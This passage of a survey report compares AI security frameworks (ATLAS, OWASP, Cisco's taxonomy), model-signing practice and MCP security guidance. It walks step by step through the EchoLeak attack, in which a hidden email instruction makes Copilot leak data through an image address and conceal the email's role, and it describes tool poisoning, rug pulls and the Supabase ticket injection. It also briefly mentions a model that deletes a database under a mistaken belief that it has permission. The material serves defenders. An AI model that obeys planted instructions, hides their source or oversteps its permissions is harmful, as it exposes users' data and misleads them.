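ATLAS follows the structure of MITRE ATT&CK, an older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. It has five kinds of entry:

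- Tactics are an attacker's goals at each stage, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it.
- Techniques are ways to achieve those goals. LLM prompt injection is one.
- Sub-techniques are more specific versions of a technique.
- Mitigations are measures that counter particular techniques.
- Case studies describe attacks and list the techniques used in each.

ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025. A later count by EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, gives 16 tactics, 170 techniques (probably including sub-techniques) and 57 case studies.

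Much of ATLAS's recent material came from a project that MITRE runs with companies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens and five banks. The project produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Outsiders can also propose entries, and MITRE now releases updates every month. The security company Zenity helped write ATLAS's techniques for agents and also supports the OWASP lists, so ideas can pass between the two.

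ATLAS gives each technique a maturity level that reflects the evidence behind it, but does not rank techniques by importance. One level, "feasible", means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Security teams can filter the catalogue by maturity to help separate established threats from emerging ones. The number of case studies is a poor guide to how often a technique occurs, because it depends partly on which attacks people choose to write up and submit.

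ATLAS is most useful for analysing how an attack works. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) used it to study OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without constant human supervision. Investigators matched their observations to ATLAS techniques, mapped the sequence of each attack and looked for choke points, which are techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking a choke point can stop several attacks at once. Through a project with companies, MITRE has also written playbooks for rehearsing attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

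Some practitioners value ATLAS mainly for its vocabulary. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) found that teams without shared terms often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality. This is one firm's experience, not a measurement, but it gives some support to the claim that shared terms help.

### EchoLeak under both taxonomies

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending the employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public accounts:

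1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for Copilot. It reads like an ordinary business request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files and follows the instructions in it.
3. Copilot puts confidential data into a web address and includes that address in its answer as an image. Microsoft's software normally removed outside links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
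4. The employee's software tries to load the image automatically. A browser rule blocks unknown websites, so the attacker's address goes through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allows. Teams fetches the address, and the data reaches the attacker's server.
5. The email also tells Copilot not to mention it, so the employee sees at most what looks like a broken image.

Fortune (2025) reported EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the employee does not have to click on anything. Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, a month before the public announcement. Microsoft found no evidence that anybody had used it against a customer. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, lists the flaw as "exploited in the wild", which conflicts with the other accounts. EchoLeak is better evidence of what an attacker could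 do than of actual losses.

Reddy and Gujral match the steps to OWASP's 2023 list. The table below uses the 2026 names for the same categories. Reddy and Gujral do not classify the attack under ATLAS, but its tactics fit the steps fairly well:

| Step | OWASP LLM list | ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Email gets past the filter | Prompt injection | Initial access, defence evasion |
| Copilot combines the email with internal files | Excessive agency | Execution, collection |
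| Copilot puts data into an image address | Improper output handling, sensitive information disclosure | Exfiltration |
| Teams fetches the address | Improper output handling, sensitive information disclosure | Exfiltration, defence evasion |
| Copilot hides the source | Misinformation | Defence evasion |

Some of the OWASP matches are loose. "Misinformation" replaced an older category about people relying too much on a model, and it describes a concealed source poorly. "Excessive agency" usually suggests a model that can do too much, but Copilot could not send an email here, and the problem was that it could read too much at once. Fidelis Security uses EchoLeak as its example of agent goal hijack, the first entry in OWASP's agentic list, so an engineer could reasonably look up the same flaw in either OWASP list.

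The OWASP categories still help the people who build the product, because they point to things a developer can change. Under excessive agency, a developer could stop Copilot from using strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. Under improper output handling, they could stop the application from loading images from addresses the model wrote. OWASP's general advice for 2026 is "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". It recommends designing the rest of the system so that a fooled model does little damage.

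ATLAS describes the attacker's behaviour in more detail than the OWASP list does. ATLAS clearly classes the instruction to hide the email as an attempt to avoid detection, but the instruction has no natural place in the OWASP list. ATLAS also keeps the steps in order, which shows that every version of the attack must end by getting data out. A monitoring team could therefore look for unusual outgoing requests, even if it could not recognise the original email.

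The order also matters because a team may work down the list and run out of time before the last entry. OWASP moved improper output handling, the category that covers how EchoLeak sent data out, from fifth place to tenth. A team that didn't reach it could leave one of the easier places to stop the attack undefended. The ranking reflects how serious people think each risk is, and is a poor guide to where a defence would be easiest or most effective.

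EchoLeak suggests another reason why prompt injection is rare in the incident data. Microsoft's advisory names the flaw by its result, an "Information Disclosure Vulnerability", while a description quoted by Aviatrix begins with the cause, "AI command injection". A classifier could put the same incident under either of OWASP's top two risks, depending on which words it gave more weight. If it tended to classify by result, it would undercount successful prompt injection attacks.

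Microsoft would not have learned from either taxonomy about the specific faults, which were an overlooked way of writing links and a Teams service that would fetch any address. The Teams fault is server-side request forgery, a known type of web vulnerability. Reddy and Gujral find it in OWASP's 2021 list for ordinary web applications, and they match the steps of the attack to long-standing NIST controls on information flow and least privilege. Microsoft also had a defence at three of the steps, and each one failed. It would be hard to blame this on fragmented guidance.

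OWASP's LLM list had one small coverage gap. The 2026 edition explicitly warns about software that automatically loads whatever a model's output points to, which Invicti describes as an addition. The list lagged behind public discussion of this danger. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Despite the gap in the list, Microsoft already knew about the problem, as its browser rule shows.

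Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so their advice on defences needs some caution. They expect strict browser rules and human approval for outside content to stop the theft. They also write that keeping outside emails away from internal questions makes EchoLeak "fail by design", but in their table of defences they mark the same measure as failing to stop the final theft.

### Omissions and differences of purpose

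In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) coded 52 ATLAS case studies against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications. They used directed content analysis, in which researchers set the categories before sorting the material. They found "substantial but uneven alignment" and three kinds of coverage gap. The work is a short paper on research in progress, presented at AMCIS, an information systems conference.

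The first is that some OWASP categories appear too rarely in the ATLAS cases, possibly because those risks do not need an attacker. A model can give harmful advice or run up a large bill through a simple mistake. ATLAS is a catalogue of what adversaries do, so adding every such mistake to it would not be sensible. ATLAS may also include a technique for a category that few of its case studies mention, so the study is better evidence about the case studies than about the whole catalogue.

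*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matched the 2025 OWASP list to CWE's types of software flaw. Nine of the ten risks had at least one counterpart, and prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427. Only misinformation had none, which is not a fault in CWE, because misinformation comes from how language models generate text rather than from a flaw in the code. Teams can therefore file most LLM risks in the system they already use for other software.

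Ogbanufe and Agrawal's second gap concerns vulnerabilities specific to one modality, meaning a type of input such as text, images or sound. ATLAS covers AI systems in general, while this OWASP list covers only applications of language models, so OWASP can fairly leave out an attack on a camera system that uses no language model. But many language models now accept images and sound, so an instruction hidden in a picture belongs on the list. The omission was real, but the August 2026 edition, published after the study, at least partly repairs it by including instructions hidden in images, audio and video.

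Their third gap is that OWASP's list does not capture how attackers prepare. Attackers may study the target or acquire tools, and ATLAS has tactics for both (reconnaissance and resource development). A developer fixing an application can do little about an attacker's research, but a team monitoring for attacks can sometimes spot it early. The gap is therefore mostly a difference of purpose, and a team with both jobs should use both taxonomies.

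*Securing the AI Supply Chain* is more useful for finding problems that both taxonomies might miss, because it starts from what developers reported. The researchers collected about 2.2 million discussions from GitHub and Hugging Face, the main websites for sharing code and AI models respectively. A search for words such as "vulnerability" found security terms in only about 1 percent of them. The researchers then trained a classifier on posts they had labelled by hand, and it marked about 14 percent of the 2.2 million discussions (312,868) as related to security. This total is rough because they tested the classifier on only 100 posts, 18 of which were about security.

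From these, they read a sample of 753 and sorted what they found into 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution. The most frequent issues included incompatible dependencies and unsafe deserialisation, the weakness that makes pickle files dangerous. OWASP's supply-chain entry covers untrusted models, so the frameworks include unsafe deserialisation, even if the list gives less detail than an engineer would want.

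A taxonomy of attacks has no strong reason to include incompatible dependencies, which ordinary software engineering already deals with. The study counts accidents as well as attacks if they undermine a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a library that stops an application from running can qualify. The posts come from people who build and use open models, so they are probably less informative about problems at a bank that rents a model from a large provider.

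More worryingly, developers found few concrete solutions to problems with models and data, and many of the fixes were indirect. Better lists would not help much with this. If nobody knows how to remove a backdoor reliably, a framework can describe the threat and ways to limit the damage, but not a complete remedy.

The study also shows that public records can lag behind attacks. When attackers inserted cryptocurrency-mining software into Ultralytics, a widely used package for AI models, developers noticed and discussed it on GitHub, but formal disclosure in a vulnerability database can take up to 392 days. OWASP draws its incident data largely from such databases, so its figures may miss recent attacks, particularly on newer systems such as agents.

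The clearest omission concerns customers who rent a model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as online services and compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations clause by clause. None of them covered what Zhou and colleagues call service integrity from the customer's point of view. In plain terms, the customer should get the model in the contract and pay the right price for it. They define it with two conditions that must hold for every request x:

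D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))

M\* is the model in the contract, and S is whatever answers the request. D measures the difference between their likely answers, and ε is the largest difference the customer will tolerate. In the second condition, c is the charge, τ_S(x) is the amount of use and π is the published price. A reseller would break the first condition by secretly answering with a cheaper model than the one it charged for, and the second by overstating the customer's use.

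This can become a security problem, though it might look more like consumer fraud. If a company tests a model for resistance to prompt injection and the reseller then substitutes another model, the tests no longer apply. OWASP's supply-chain entry comes closest to covering this, but a customer who only sends requests to a service has no model file to inspect. The unbounded consumption entry mainly concerns people who overuse a service, not a provider that overcharges for it.

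Zhou and colleagues do not show how often providers cheat, so the gap is real but its importance is uncertain. Adding it to a list would also be only a start, because customers cannot set up on their own any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider that the paper reviews. Researchers have given the subject little attention. Of the studies reviewed, 44.2 percent concentrate on whether a model behaves as it should, while service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together account for 13.3 percent. The true imbalance may be larger, because the review included only a representative selection of the work on model behaviour.

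### Cisco's integrated taxonomy

Cisco responded to partial coverage by building one taxonomy for everything. Chang and colleagues divide attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. For example, the objective "goal hijacking" contains four techniques, including direct prompt injection. They add 25 categories of harmful content, plus lists of threats to supply chains and to MCP.

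The main argument for this design is that a single attack can involve both security and content safety. Chang and colleagues give the example of a prompt injection that gets past a content filter and extracts training data at the same time. With one taxonomy, a red team could plan tests for both problems together, which helps a company that has to prevent harmful content as well as break-ins. OWASP and ATLAS mostly leave out harmful content because it is not their subject.

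Cisco's case is weaker where it criticizes the other frameworks' security coverage. Its December 2025 comparison gives ATLAS a "no" for systems with several agents and tools, but ATLAS had added techniques for agents that autumn (fourteen, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*). Those techniques may not have covered groups of cooperating agents, in which case "partial" would have been fair. The comparison also gives OWASP a "no" for handling several types of input, but OWASP's 2026 LLM list has since added hidden instructions in images and sound. Existing taxonomies can fill such gaps by adding entries.

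Cisco describes the field as fragmented, but its own taxonomy adds another list. Agent goal hijack in OWASP's agentic list, goal hijacking in Cisco's taxonomy and LLM prompt injection in ATLAS overlap heavily, and somebody has to work out how they relate. OWASP's 2026 LLM list has an appendix that maps its risks to nine other frameworks. Linking all ten to each other directly would take 45 crosswalks, and an eleventh framework would make it 55. A central database such as OpenCRE needs fewer links, but people still have to maintain them. OWASP's appendix refers to a fixed version of each framework, so its links stay accurate for those versions, but ATLAS changes every month.

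Cisco could also have proposed its new entries to the existing taxonomies that lacked them. MITRE accepts proposals from outsiders, and a Cisco researcher sat on the review board for OWASP's agentic list. A company has reasons to keep its own taxonomy, because it can change the entries without waiting for a committee and its products need consistent labels. Those reasons matter much less to a team that does not use Cisco's products. If that team already works with ATLAS and the OWASP lists, it would probably gain more from better links between them than from learning a third set of names, unless it also has to deal with harmful content.

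## Signing model files

Most shared frameworks for AI security are documents, but work on signing models has also produced a tool that people can run. It helps deployers who download a model, often from a model hub (a website for sharing models), and can't tell by looking at the files whether they are the ones the developer released. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, describes how an attacker could break into the storage, point the download at another version or change the files in transit. In each case the server would start as usual and run the wrong model.

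Publishing a hash beside the model gives little protection against an attacker, who can usually replace both. A digital signature is harder to replace, because it ties the hash to a particular person or company.

### How signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, maintains free software called model-signing. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the file format it uses, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains the reasoning behind each step:

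1. **Hash the files.** The software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. It can hash a very large file in portions to save time.
2. **Write the manifest.** It lists every file with its hash.
3. **Sign the manifest.** The developer signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Developers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a free service that checks the developer's login and issues a certificate that soon expires.
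4. **Record the signature.** Sigstore adds the event to a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Developers who use their own keys can skip this step.
5. **Verify before loading.** The deployer says whose signature to expect. The software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose a model has three files, and an attacker adds a hidden instruction to the chat template, which arranges a user's message into the form the model expects. With invented and shortened hashes, the deployer's check would look like this:

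| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e…a4 | 7c1e…a4 | Yes |
| Tokenizer | 02bd…9f | 02bd…9f | Yes |
| Chat template | e90b…17 | 35fd…c2 | No |

That one mismatch makes verification fail, even though the weights are intact. The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the developer's signature would no longer match it. If the attacker signed the altered manifest with their own key, the signature would be valid but from the wrong person, so the deployer has to name the expected signer. IBM tells users of its Granite models which email address to check for.

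The example also shows why the manifest should cover the whole folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack that works partly through templates and found that signing only some files, such as the weights, did not protect the running system. Signing and checking the full release would have stopped the attack, but doing so is rare on open model hubs, where people treat templates as freely editable.

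CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends verifying the signature just before loading the model into memory. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instead describes signing just before publication, so verifying the signature can't detect earlier tampering inside the company.

### How CoSAI and OpenSSF divided the work

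OpenSSF released version 1.0 of model-signing in April 2025 and published the format as a specification, OMS, in June. CoSAI's board approved its guidance on model signing that September. OpenSSF supplies the format and the software, while CoSAI explains who should sign, when to check signatures and which format to choose.

CoSAI considered several alternatives, including Notary, a tool for signing software containers, and Amazon's signing service. It recommends OMS because OMS can handle very large models in any file format and does not tie users to one company's cloud. These reasons are sensible, but CoSAI gives no measurements to support its claims that some of the alternatives are slow or scale badly.

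CoSAI was not a neutral judge either, because Mihai Maruseac of Google, who leads the OpenSSF project, was an editor of CoSAI's paper, and two other leaders of the project, from NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, contributed to it. The overlap helped, though, because the two groups ended up promoting one format instead of two. OpenSSF has since started meeting every two weeks with CoSAI and other groups that work on securing AI development.

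CoSAI overstates some of the benefits of signing. It says the risk of a dishonest model hub altering a model is "completely eliminated", but this is true only for deployers who check the signature. It also says signing makes developers immune to claims of negligence. A signature could help a developer show that somebody else altered a model, but it would be no defence if the developer had trained the model carelessly.

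### Provenance records

A signature on a manifest supports what CoSAI calls an integrity claim, which says that these are the files a particular person or company signed. A provenance claim describes how the files were made. For ordinary software, a SLSA provenance record names the source code, its exact version and the automated process that built the program. For a model, CoSAI's version would name the training process and its inputs, such as datasets and any earlier model the developer started from. CoSAI adds a third type, property claims, such as a model's score on a particular test.

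Provenance records would be most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers found that a dataset contained poisoned examples, a deployer could search the records for models trained on it. With only an integrity signature, the deployer would know who released each model but would have to ask every developer what data they had used. A company could also use provenance records to automatically block models trained on data from sources it did not trust.

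These records are harder to produce for models than for most software, because a model can have a long history of training, fine-tuning and conversion by different people. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) describes a group that is working out how far back a deployer should check. The project has proposed combining records in one file, since a model could otherwise come with more metadata files than model files.

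CoSAI's paper defines three levels of maturity. An organisation starts by signing each model, then links the signatures of related models, and finally keeps detailed provenance records that software can check against the organisation's policies. The rating scale CoSAI is preparing, the Artifact Integrity Maturity Model, expands on these levels. OpenSSF describes it as an extension of SLSA's levels.

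A provenance record is still a claim by whoever signed it. A developer could accurately name a dataset without knowing it was poisoned, or could leave a dataset out. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that SLSA also does not record how a file gets from the build to the user.

### What a signature can't show

A valid signature doesn't mean a model is safe. If the developer trained the model on poisoned data, verification will still succeed. Signing doesn't make a Pickle file safe to load either, and CoSAI suggests that companies set a separate policy on whether to allow such files.

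Signatures also depend on the security of the signer's account. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, points out that when a software registry signs whatever people upload, a release uploaded with a stolen login token gets the same signature as a real one. The same could happen on a model hub that signs uploads automatically. Sigstore's short-lived certificates should limit the damage from a theft, but Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports a flaw that could give someone with a single stolen token permanent access to signing. The public log helps if developers check it, and the instructions for *model-signing 1.1.1* advise them to watch for signatures made in their name.

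A more common difficulty is that many people do not run the files the developer signed. To fit a model on an ordinary computer, somebody usually quantises it, storing each weight less precisely to make the file smaller. This changes the weights file, so the original signature no longer applies. Whoever made the smaller copy could sign it, but that would show only who made it, not whether it came faithfully from the original.

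To check the copy, a deployer would have to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the conversion as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the smaller file, W the original weights, θ the recipe for shrinking them, C the data used to tune the process, and M the other parts, such as the tokenizer. E is the computing environment, including the compiler and the type of chip. A change in any of these inputs can change Q, even if everyone involved is honest.

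Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for these smaller copies. None recorded the environment, partly because GGUF has no place for it, so none gave a deployer everything needed to repeat the conversion. Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce the main files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. They could not reproduce any from the published information alone, but after they added a missing compiler setting and, for some models, a more detailed recipe, seven of eight matched exactly on one common type of processor.

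This suggests that better records would solve much of the problem. OMS and CoSAI's guidance allow for signing converted models, but Liu and Tsai found no current specification that requires tying the tuning data to the result. This is a real coverage gap, and it affects widely downloaded files.

### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog, and it marks them with a badge. One of its examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on it proves that the files came from NVIDIA, but a deployer would need a signature from Meta to connect them to the original developer. OpenSSF reported in early 2026 that IBM and Cohere had also adopted model signing. IBM says it released its signing feature partly to get feedback.

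It is less clear whether Kaggle, Google's model hub, has fully integrated OMS. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists it among the hubs that have, but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, Kaggle signed models automatically during upload, so developers did not have to learn a new tool.

There appears to be no public count of models with an OMS signature. The closest figures concern a different kind of signature, which developers can attach to each change they upload to Hugging Face. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that in 2023 developers had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes, or less than 0.1 percent, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. These figures predate OMS, so they are only a baseline.

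The study also compared Hugging Face with three places where people share ordinary software:

| Service | Share signed in 2023 | Share of signatures that were valid | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 97.1% | 72.9% | Signing mandatory since 2005 |
| Docker Hub | 1.0% | 100% | Built-in signing tool, use optional |
| PyPI | 0.2% | 48.4% | Optional, then withdrawn in May 2023 |
| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 23.9% | Optional |

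Docker Hub's tool seems to have prevented mistakes without persuading many people to sign. Signing there rose after the site began showing more information about where software came from, and signing on PyPI fell after PyPI removed features that encouraged it. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the largest software supply-chain attacks ever, had no discernible effect on signing. The services differ in other ways, so these changes don't prove cause and effect, but a hub's rules and design seem to matter more than a good tool or a major attack.

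Data on how often signatures are checked are even scarcer. NVIDIA explains how customers can verify a model but doesn't say how many do. Kliukovkin studied KServe, software that many organisations use to run models on groups of servers, and found that models are usually downloaded without any check. Operators can set up automatic checks on ordinary software containers before the containers start, but they still have to check a downloaded model's signature manually.

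The check can add very little delay if the model is hashed while it downloads, so speed is not a good reason to skip it. In Kliukovkin's tests, this method added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, whereas hashing in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 percent. He has proposed building the faster method into KServe, and the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

### Unsafe file formats

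Unlike a signature, a safe file format protects even people who never check the files they load. Hugging Face introduced Safetensors in 2022 as an alternative to Pickle. It stores a model as plain data, so loading the file can't run hidden commands, as loading a Pickle file can.

The move away from Pickle is incomplete. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found Pickle-based models in 929 (9.3 percent) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, two of which also sign models. An estimate cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026) put Pickle at 80 percent of open models in 2023. Pickle use has probably fallen since then, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the newer one leaves out older and less popular repositories. The picture is worse across all models, of which only 6.6 percent use Safetensors,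 according to a finding cited in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026).

Download counts are harder to interpret. *PickleFuzzer* also cites a rise in monthly downloads of repositories with Pickle models, from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. But *PickleBall* (2025) found that repositories with both Pickle and Safetensors versions accounted for 1.70 billion monthly downloads, and many of those downloads may have been of the safe version.

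Hugging Face scans Pickle files for malicious code, which helps but creates extra work. Qin and colleagues tested the scanner it uses, PickleScan, on 706 harmless models, and it wrongly flagged 177. A team that sees this many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

### Whether a common specification was enough

OMS gave publishers a ready-made format, and OpenSSF credits CoSAI's paper with helping adoption. But nearly all the known adopters were already involved in the work. Engineers from NVIDIA and Google helped write the specification, an IBM employee contributed to CoSAI's paper, and a Cohere employee co-led the workstream behind it. These companies might have signed their models anyway, so adoption by companies with no part in the project would be much better evidence that the format and paper helped.

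So far, the specification has changed what a few large publishers do, but there is little sign that it has changed what ordinary developers or deployers do. Google (2023) planned to build signing into the software that saves and loads models, and to have hubs display a badge. More than two years later, integration with that software and with more hubs was still on OpenSSF's roadmap. The remaining gap is mostly a practice gap, since instructions and a free tool are available but few people have a reason to use them. Maven Central created one by requiring signatures, but OpenSSF's plans for early 2026 mention no such requirement for model hubs.

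## Security guidance for the Model Context Protocol

Developers adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP) before there was much shared advice on using it safely. Anthropic released it in November 2024 so that developers would not have to write a new connector for every pairing of an AI application and an outside service. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the internet-scanning company Censys could find more than 21,000 MCP endpoints on the public internet.

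### How a tool call works

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the latest support tickets, which are in a company database. MCP divides the work between a host (the application the employee uses), a client inside the host that manages the connection, and a server that offers tools:

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. For each one, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool accepts.
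2. The host gives this text to the model along with the employee's question. The model chooses a tool, such as one that reads tickets, and fills in the inputs.
3. The client sends the call to the server, which carries it out with whatever access it has to the database.
4. The server returns the tickets as text. The model reads them and either writes the summary or calls another tool.

The server can be a program on the employee's computer or a service on the internet. Anyone who knows an internet server's address can try to call it.

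Trust can fail at four points in this exchange:

- The server's identity: MCP doesn't require a server to prove who runs it. In an example from *MCP-38*, an attacker could publish a "google_drive_connector" and wait for people who wanted "google-drive-connector".
- The user's permissions: Many servers hold powerful credentials for other services. A server that doesn't check whose request it is handling can let a stranger act with somebody else's access, a problem that security engineers call a "confused deputy".
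- The tool description: The model reads descriptions in order to choose a tool, so a malicious server can hide instructions there ("tool poisoning"). In a rug pull, the server adds them after the user has approved the tool.
- The returned content: Even an honest server can return text that an attacker wrote. CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) cites a demonstration involving the database company Supabase, in which instructions planted in a support ticket could make a coding assistant reveal private tables.

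Web developers have long handled identity and permissions, often with a standard called OAuth. The user logs in with the service that holds the data, and the service issues a token that lets an application do certain things for a limited time. The application never sees the password. OAuth would not have stopped the Supabase attack, though, because the malicious text came through a server the assistant was allowed to use. Narrower database access would have limited the damage.

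### How the rules and the advice developed

MCP has had five versions, which Dhamsania (2026) compares in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*. The main changes and the outside guidance came in this order:

- 5 November 2024: The first version leaves authorisation (deciding who may use a server, and for what) entirely to developers.
- 26 March 2025: The second version adds authorisation rules based on OAuth. The specification from Model Context Protocol (2025) makes them optional.
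- 22 April 2025: OWASP has begun work on MCP. Sotiropoulos (2025), in *Securing AI’s New Frontier*, argues that open communities can respond to new risks faster than formal standards bodies.
- 18 June 2025: The third version requires clients to say which server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for another. Model Context Protocol (2025) also adds a page of security advice. Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, notes that MCP servers no longer have to handle logins themselves, because a separate authorisation server does it.
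- 25 November 2025: The fourth version lets a server ask for extra permissions as it needs them, according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2025).
- December 2025: *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), an academic overview, argues for treating attacks and honest mistakes together. One of its examples is a model that deletes a database because it wrongly believes it has permission.
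- 8 January 2026: CoSAI's board approves its paper on MCP security.
- March 2026: The research group Vulcan Research publishes MCP-38.
- May 2026: The US National Security Agency (NSA) publishes its own guidance.
- 28 July 2026: The fifth version, the largest revision so far, tightens several OAuth rules.

CoSAI's paper came fourteen months after the protocol, but the protocol had authorisation rules within five months and its own security page within eight. The period with almost no guidance was short, but many developers built their first servers during it.

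OWASP also has a Top 10 for MCP. Its first entry is mishandling tokens and other secrets, such as by writing passwords into code or keeping them in a model's memory. According to Dhamsania, only two of the ten risks lie in the text an agent reads, and the other eight concern infrastructure, including credentials and identity.

Sources disagree about whether the protocol requires authorisation. The July 2026 text, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), still makes it optional and says that internet servers that support it "should" follow the OAuth rules. Yet SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported that this version would mandate OAuth, and *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as mandatory from March 2025. Both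 may mean that developers who choose to add authorisation must use OAuth. A company that took these summaries literally could wrongly assume that every up-to-date server checks who is calling it.

### CoSAI's threats and MCP-38

CoSAI sorts MCP threats into twelve categories, such as poor access control, supply-chain failures and insufficient logging. It puts the total at nearly forty threats, but its list has 34. CoSAI classifies seven as specific to MCP, eight as known threats that take a different form in MCP, and nineteen, more than half, as conventional security threats.

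CoSAI says little about how it chose the threats. It starts from three cases that it calls significant security incidents, although they are not all of the same kind. The first was a flaw at the software company Asana in May 2025, which mixed data between customers and affected up to 1,000 organisations. The second was a vulnerability in a WordPress plugin, which CoSAI says affected more than 100,000 sites. The third was the Supabase demonstration.

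The paper had more than twenty contributors, from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Anthropic. CoSAI says it is working with the people who maintain MCP, so the protocol could adopt the paper's recommendations. Anthropic created MCP and therefore helped to write an assessment of its own work.

*MCP-38* explains its method in more detail. Its three authors worked in four steps:

1. They divided MCP into four surfaces (user interaction, client, protocol and server) and asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each.
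2. They compared the results with OWASP's lists, MITRE ATT&CK and academic work, to see which threats were already fully described.
3. They kept only threats for which they had evidence, either from real systems or from laboratory tests.
4. They grouped the remaining 38 by the kind of remedy each needs.

Laboratory attacks and some companies' published reports count as evidence in the third step, so an entry on the list may never have caused harm in practice.

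The two lists overlap heavily. Both include tool poisoning, stolen tokens, excessive permissions and "shadow" servers that an organisation doesn't know it has. Some of the differences are only in how much prominence a threat gets:

| Threat | CoSAI | MCP-38 |
|---|---|---|
| Rug pull | Example within other entries | Own entry |
| DNS rebinding | Example within a category | Own entry |
| Server-side request forgery (making a server fetch an address the attacker chose) | No entry | Part of an entry on web vulnerabilities |
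| Cross-site request forgery (making a user's browser send a request the user didn't intend) | Own entry | No separate entry |
| Outdated login methods, such as fixed API keys | Own entry | No separate entry |
| Combining harmless tools to leak data | No entry | Own entry |
| Biasing the model towards one tool | No entry | Own entry |
| Corrupting the context that several agents share | No entry | Own entry |

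*MCP-38* also has entries for agents that drift from their original task and for attackers who study a server's tool list to find targets. Its additions are mostly about how models and agents behave, while CoSAI's are mostly about web security. CoSAI also gives separate advice for local servers, servers with one customer and servers with many, so a company can more easily find what applies to it.

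CoSAI and *MCP-38* describe DNS rebinding differently. CoSAI treats it as a way for an outsider to reach a server that should be accessible only on the user's own machine, and recommends connecting to local servers without HTTP. *MCP-38* summarises it as a way to redirect a client to an attacker's server, which would call for checking the server's identity. That check would not protect a local server from an outsider, so a developer who looked up the term in only one of the lists could choose the wrong defence. The conflict is small, but it is one of the clearer examples of inconsistent terms affecting what people would do.

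The two efforts also fit the definition of fragmentation better than most. CoSAI released a precise list of protocol-level threats two months before *MCP-38* claimed that nobody had published one. The paper doesn't cite CoSAI, even though many entries in the two lists have nearly the same names, including "Excessive Permissions / Overexposure" and "File System Exposure / Path Traversal". A common source may explain the similar names, since the paper cites a list by the security company Adversa AI, and Alex Polyakov of that company helped lead CoSAI's workstream.

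The duplication is probably more wasteful than dangerous, because the two lists give largely compatible advice. Both recommend narrow permissions, short-lived tokens and a gateway (a single point that all tool calls pass through) to log what agents do.

Neither list shows how many of the threats a company can defend against with existing products. *MCP-38* examines five security tools and puts their combined coverage at no more than 18 of the 38 threats. Its table supports a lower figure, because it contains only ten different threats once duplicates are removed. None of the five tools covers indirect prompt injection, the method used in the Supabase demonstration.

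### Guidance that the protocol has overtaken

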